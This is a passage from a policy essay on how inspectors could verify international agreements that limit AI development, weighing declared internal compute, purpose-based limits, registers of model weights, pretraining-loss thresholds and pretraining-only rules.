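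The test still works at a cluster that serves only customers. But companies have good reasons to mix uses, as DeepSeek does when it moves idle machines to research at night. At a mixed site, the inspector needs a separate figure for internal use to tell from customer traffic whether any chips are unaccounted for.

### Declaring and sampling internal use

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its computing. For each job, the company would log the chip-hours and details such as the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. The categories of use would include R&D, external inference, internal inference and monitoring. In their invented example, a company reduces R&D that makes AI more capable from 66% of its computing to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers.

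If operators declared their internal use, inspectors could apply familiar checks to it. They could recompute samples, ask staff about their requests and compare the declared chip-hours with power readings. An honest operator could explain its low external traffic without pretending that every chip serves a customer. Inspectors could also question a declaration more easily than a vague claim that the chips were idle or busy with private work.

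The operator would still be describing its own jobs. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, or 6,000 chips on a cluster of 100,000.

Recomputation can't show what happened to an answer after a model wrote it. Baker and colleagues want verification to cover developers' training data as well as their models and code. If it did, inspectors could search the next model's declared training data for outputs from supposed evaluations. They would miss any output that the operator had taken to an undeclared site.

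Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate computing, and says that outside evaluators working at Anthropic will monitor such figures. But Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR had at least seen the evidence and could publish its main conclusions, but under an international agreement, the inspector might represent the government of one of those developers.

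### Limits based on purpose

An agreement could instead limit computing that makes AI more capable, whether it is training or inference, so that operators could not escape the limit by switching from one to the other. Generating rollouts or synthetic data and running research agents would count if they contributed to a more capable model.

In Tadepalli's model, a company that cut its R&D computing from 66% to 20% of a fixed total would make progress at about 58% of its previous speed, if research labour stayed the same. A limit on R&D computing can therefore slow a company considerably, but progress slows by a much smaller percentage than chip-hours fall. If the company used the freed chips to run more research agents, the added labour would offset part of the slowdown, so the definition of R&D computing would have to count those agents.

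In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that a usable definition must slow AI progress, hold up when companies try to relabel their work, and be simple enough for experts to agree on most cases. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would leave no room for safety research or public access to models. They accept that some boundaries will be unclear, and would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

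Purpose is much harder to measure than traffic. An engineer might use an agent to fix software that supports both a customer service and a training run. An evaluation might reveal a safety problem and also show researchers how to improve the model. An inspector could examine job descriptions, code and later uses of the output, but would often still have to use judgement.

A waiting period is a narrower rule of the same kind. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei has proposed that a law require 60 to 90 days. The start and end dates are clear, but during the wait an inspector would still have to tell a permitted safety test from forbidden research by the same model.

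### Limits based on changes to a model

A rule could also cover any change to a model's weights. The operator would give the inspector a hash of every declared version and would need permission for large or repeated changes. This rule would catch reinforcement learning even when 90% of the time went to inference, and inspectors wouldn't need to know why a researcher asked a question.

The rule would permit unlimited synthetic data, provided that nobody trained on it. It would also have to allow for ordinary updates and for customers who adapt models to their own needs. A register of declared weights can't reveal undeclared ones, so inspectors would still have to account for every chip that could hold them.

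Another approach is to test the finished model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A company would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also discusses the measure's advantages and drawbacks.

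An inspector with the pretrained model and suitable test texts could check a loss limit directly, without counting chips or classifying jobs. But reinforcement learning can make the final model much better at tasks without changing the pretraining loss, so a developer could comply with the limit while running far more rollouts. The agreement would need another measure for the finished model, and its inspectors would need access to models that the developer might never release.

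### Limiting the claim to pretraining

Negotiators could accept that traffic tests are useful mainly against large pretraining runs. Scher and Thiergart focus on these runs because their size is sometimes a rough guide to a model's risk. Existing laws also use the size of training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators still rely on developers' own figures.

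A narrow rule would be easier to verify. Inspectors can look for large pretraining runs in a site's power use and internal traffic. Companies could keep their evaluations, research agents and much of their other internal work private.

The drawback is that a developer could comply while using its freed chips to improve an existing model through reinforcement learning. The LessWrong commenter suspected that Anthropic would spend its pretraining delay on post-training, which this kind of agreement would allow. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover post-training or inference as well.

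External traffic would not be sufficient evidence even if the agreement limited pretraining. If the agreement allows unlimited internal inference, an operator can truthfully say that half its chips serve no outside users. The inspector would then have to use internal traffic, power readings or recomputation to show that those chips weren't pretraining a model.
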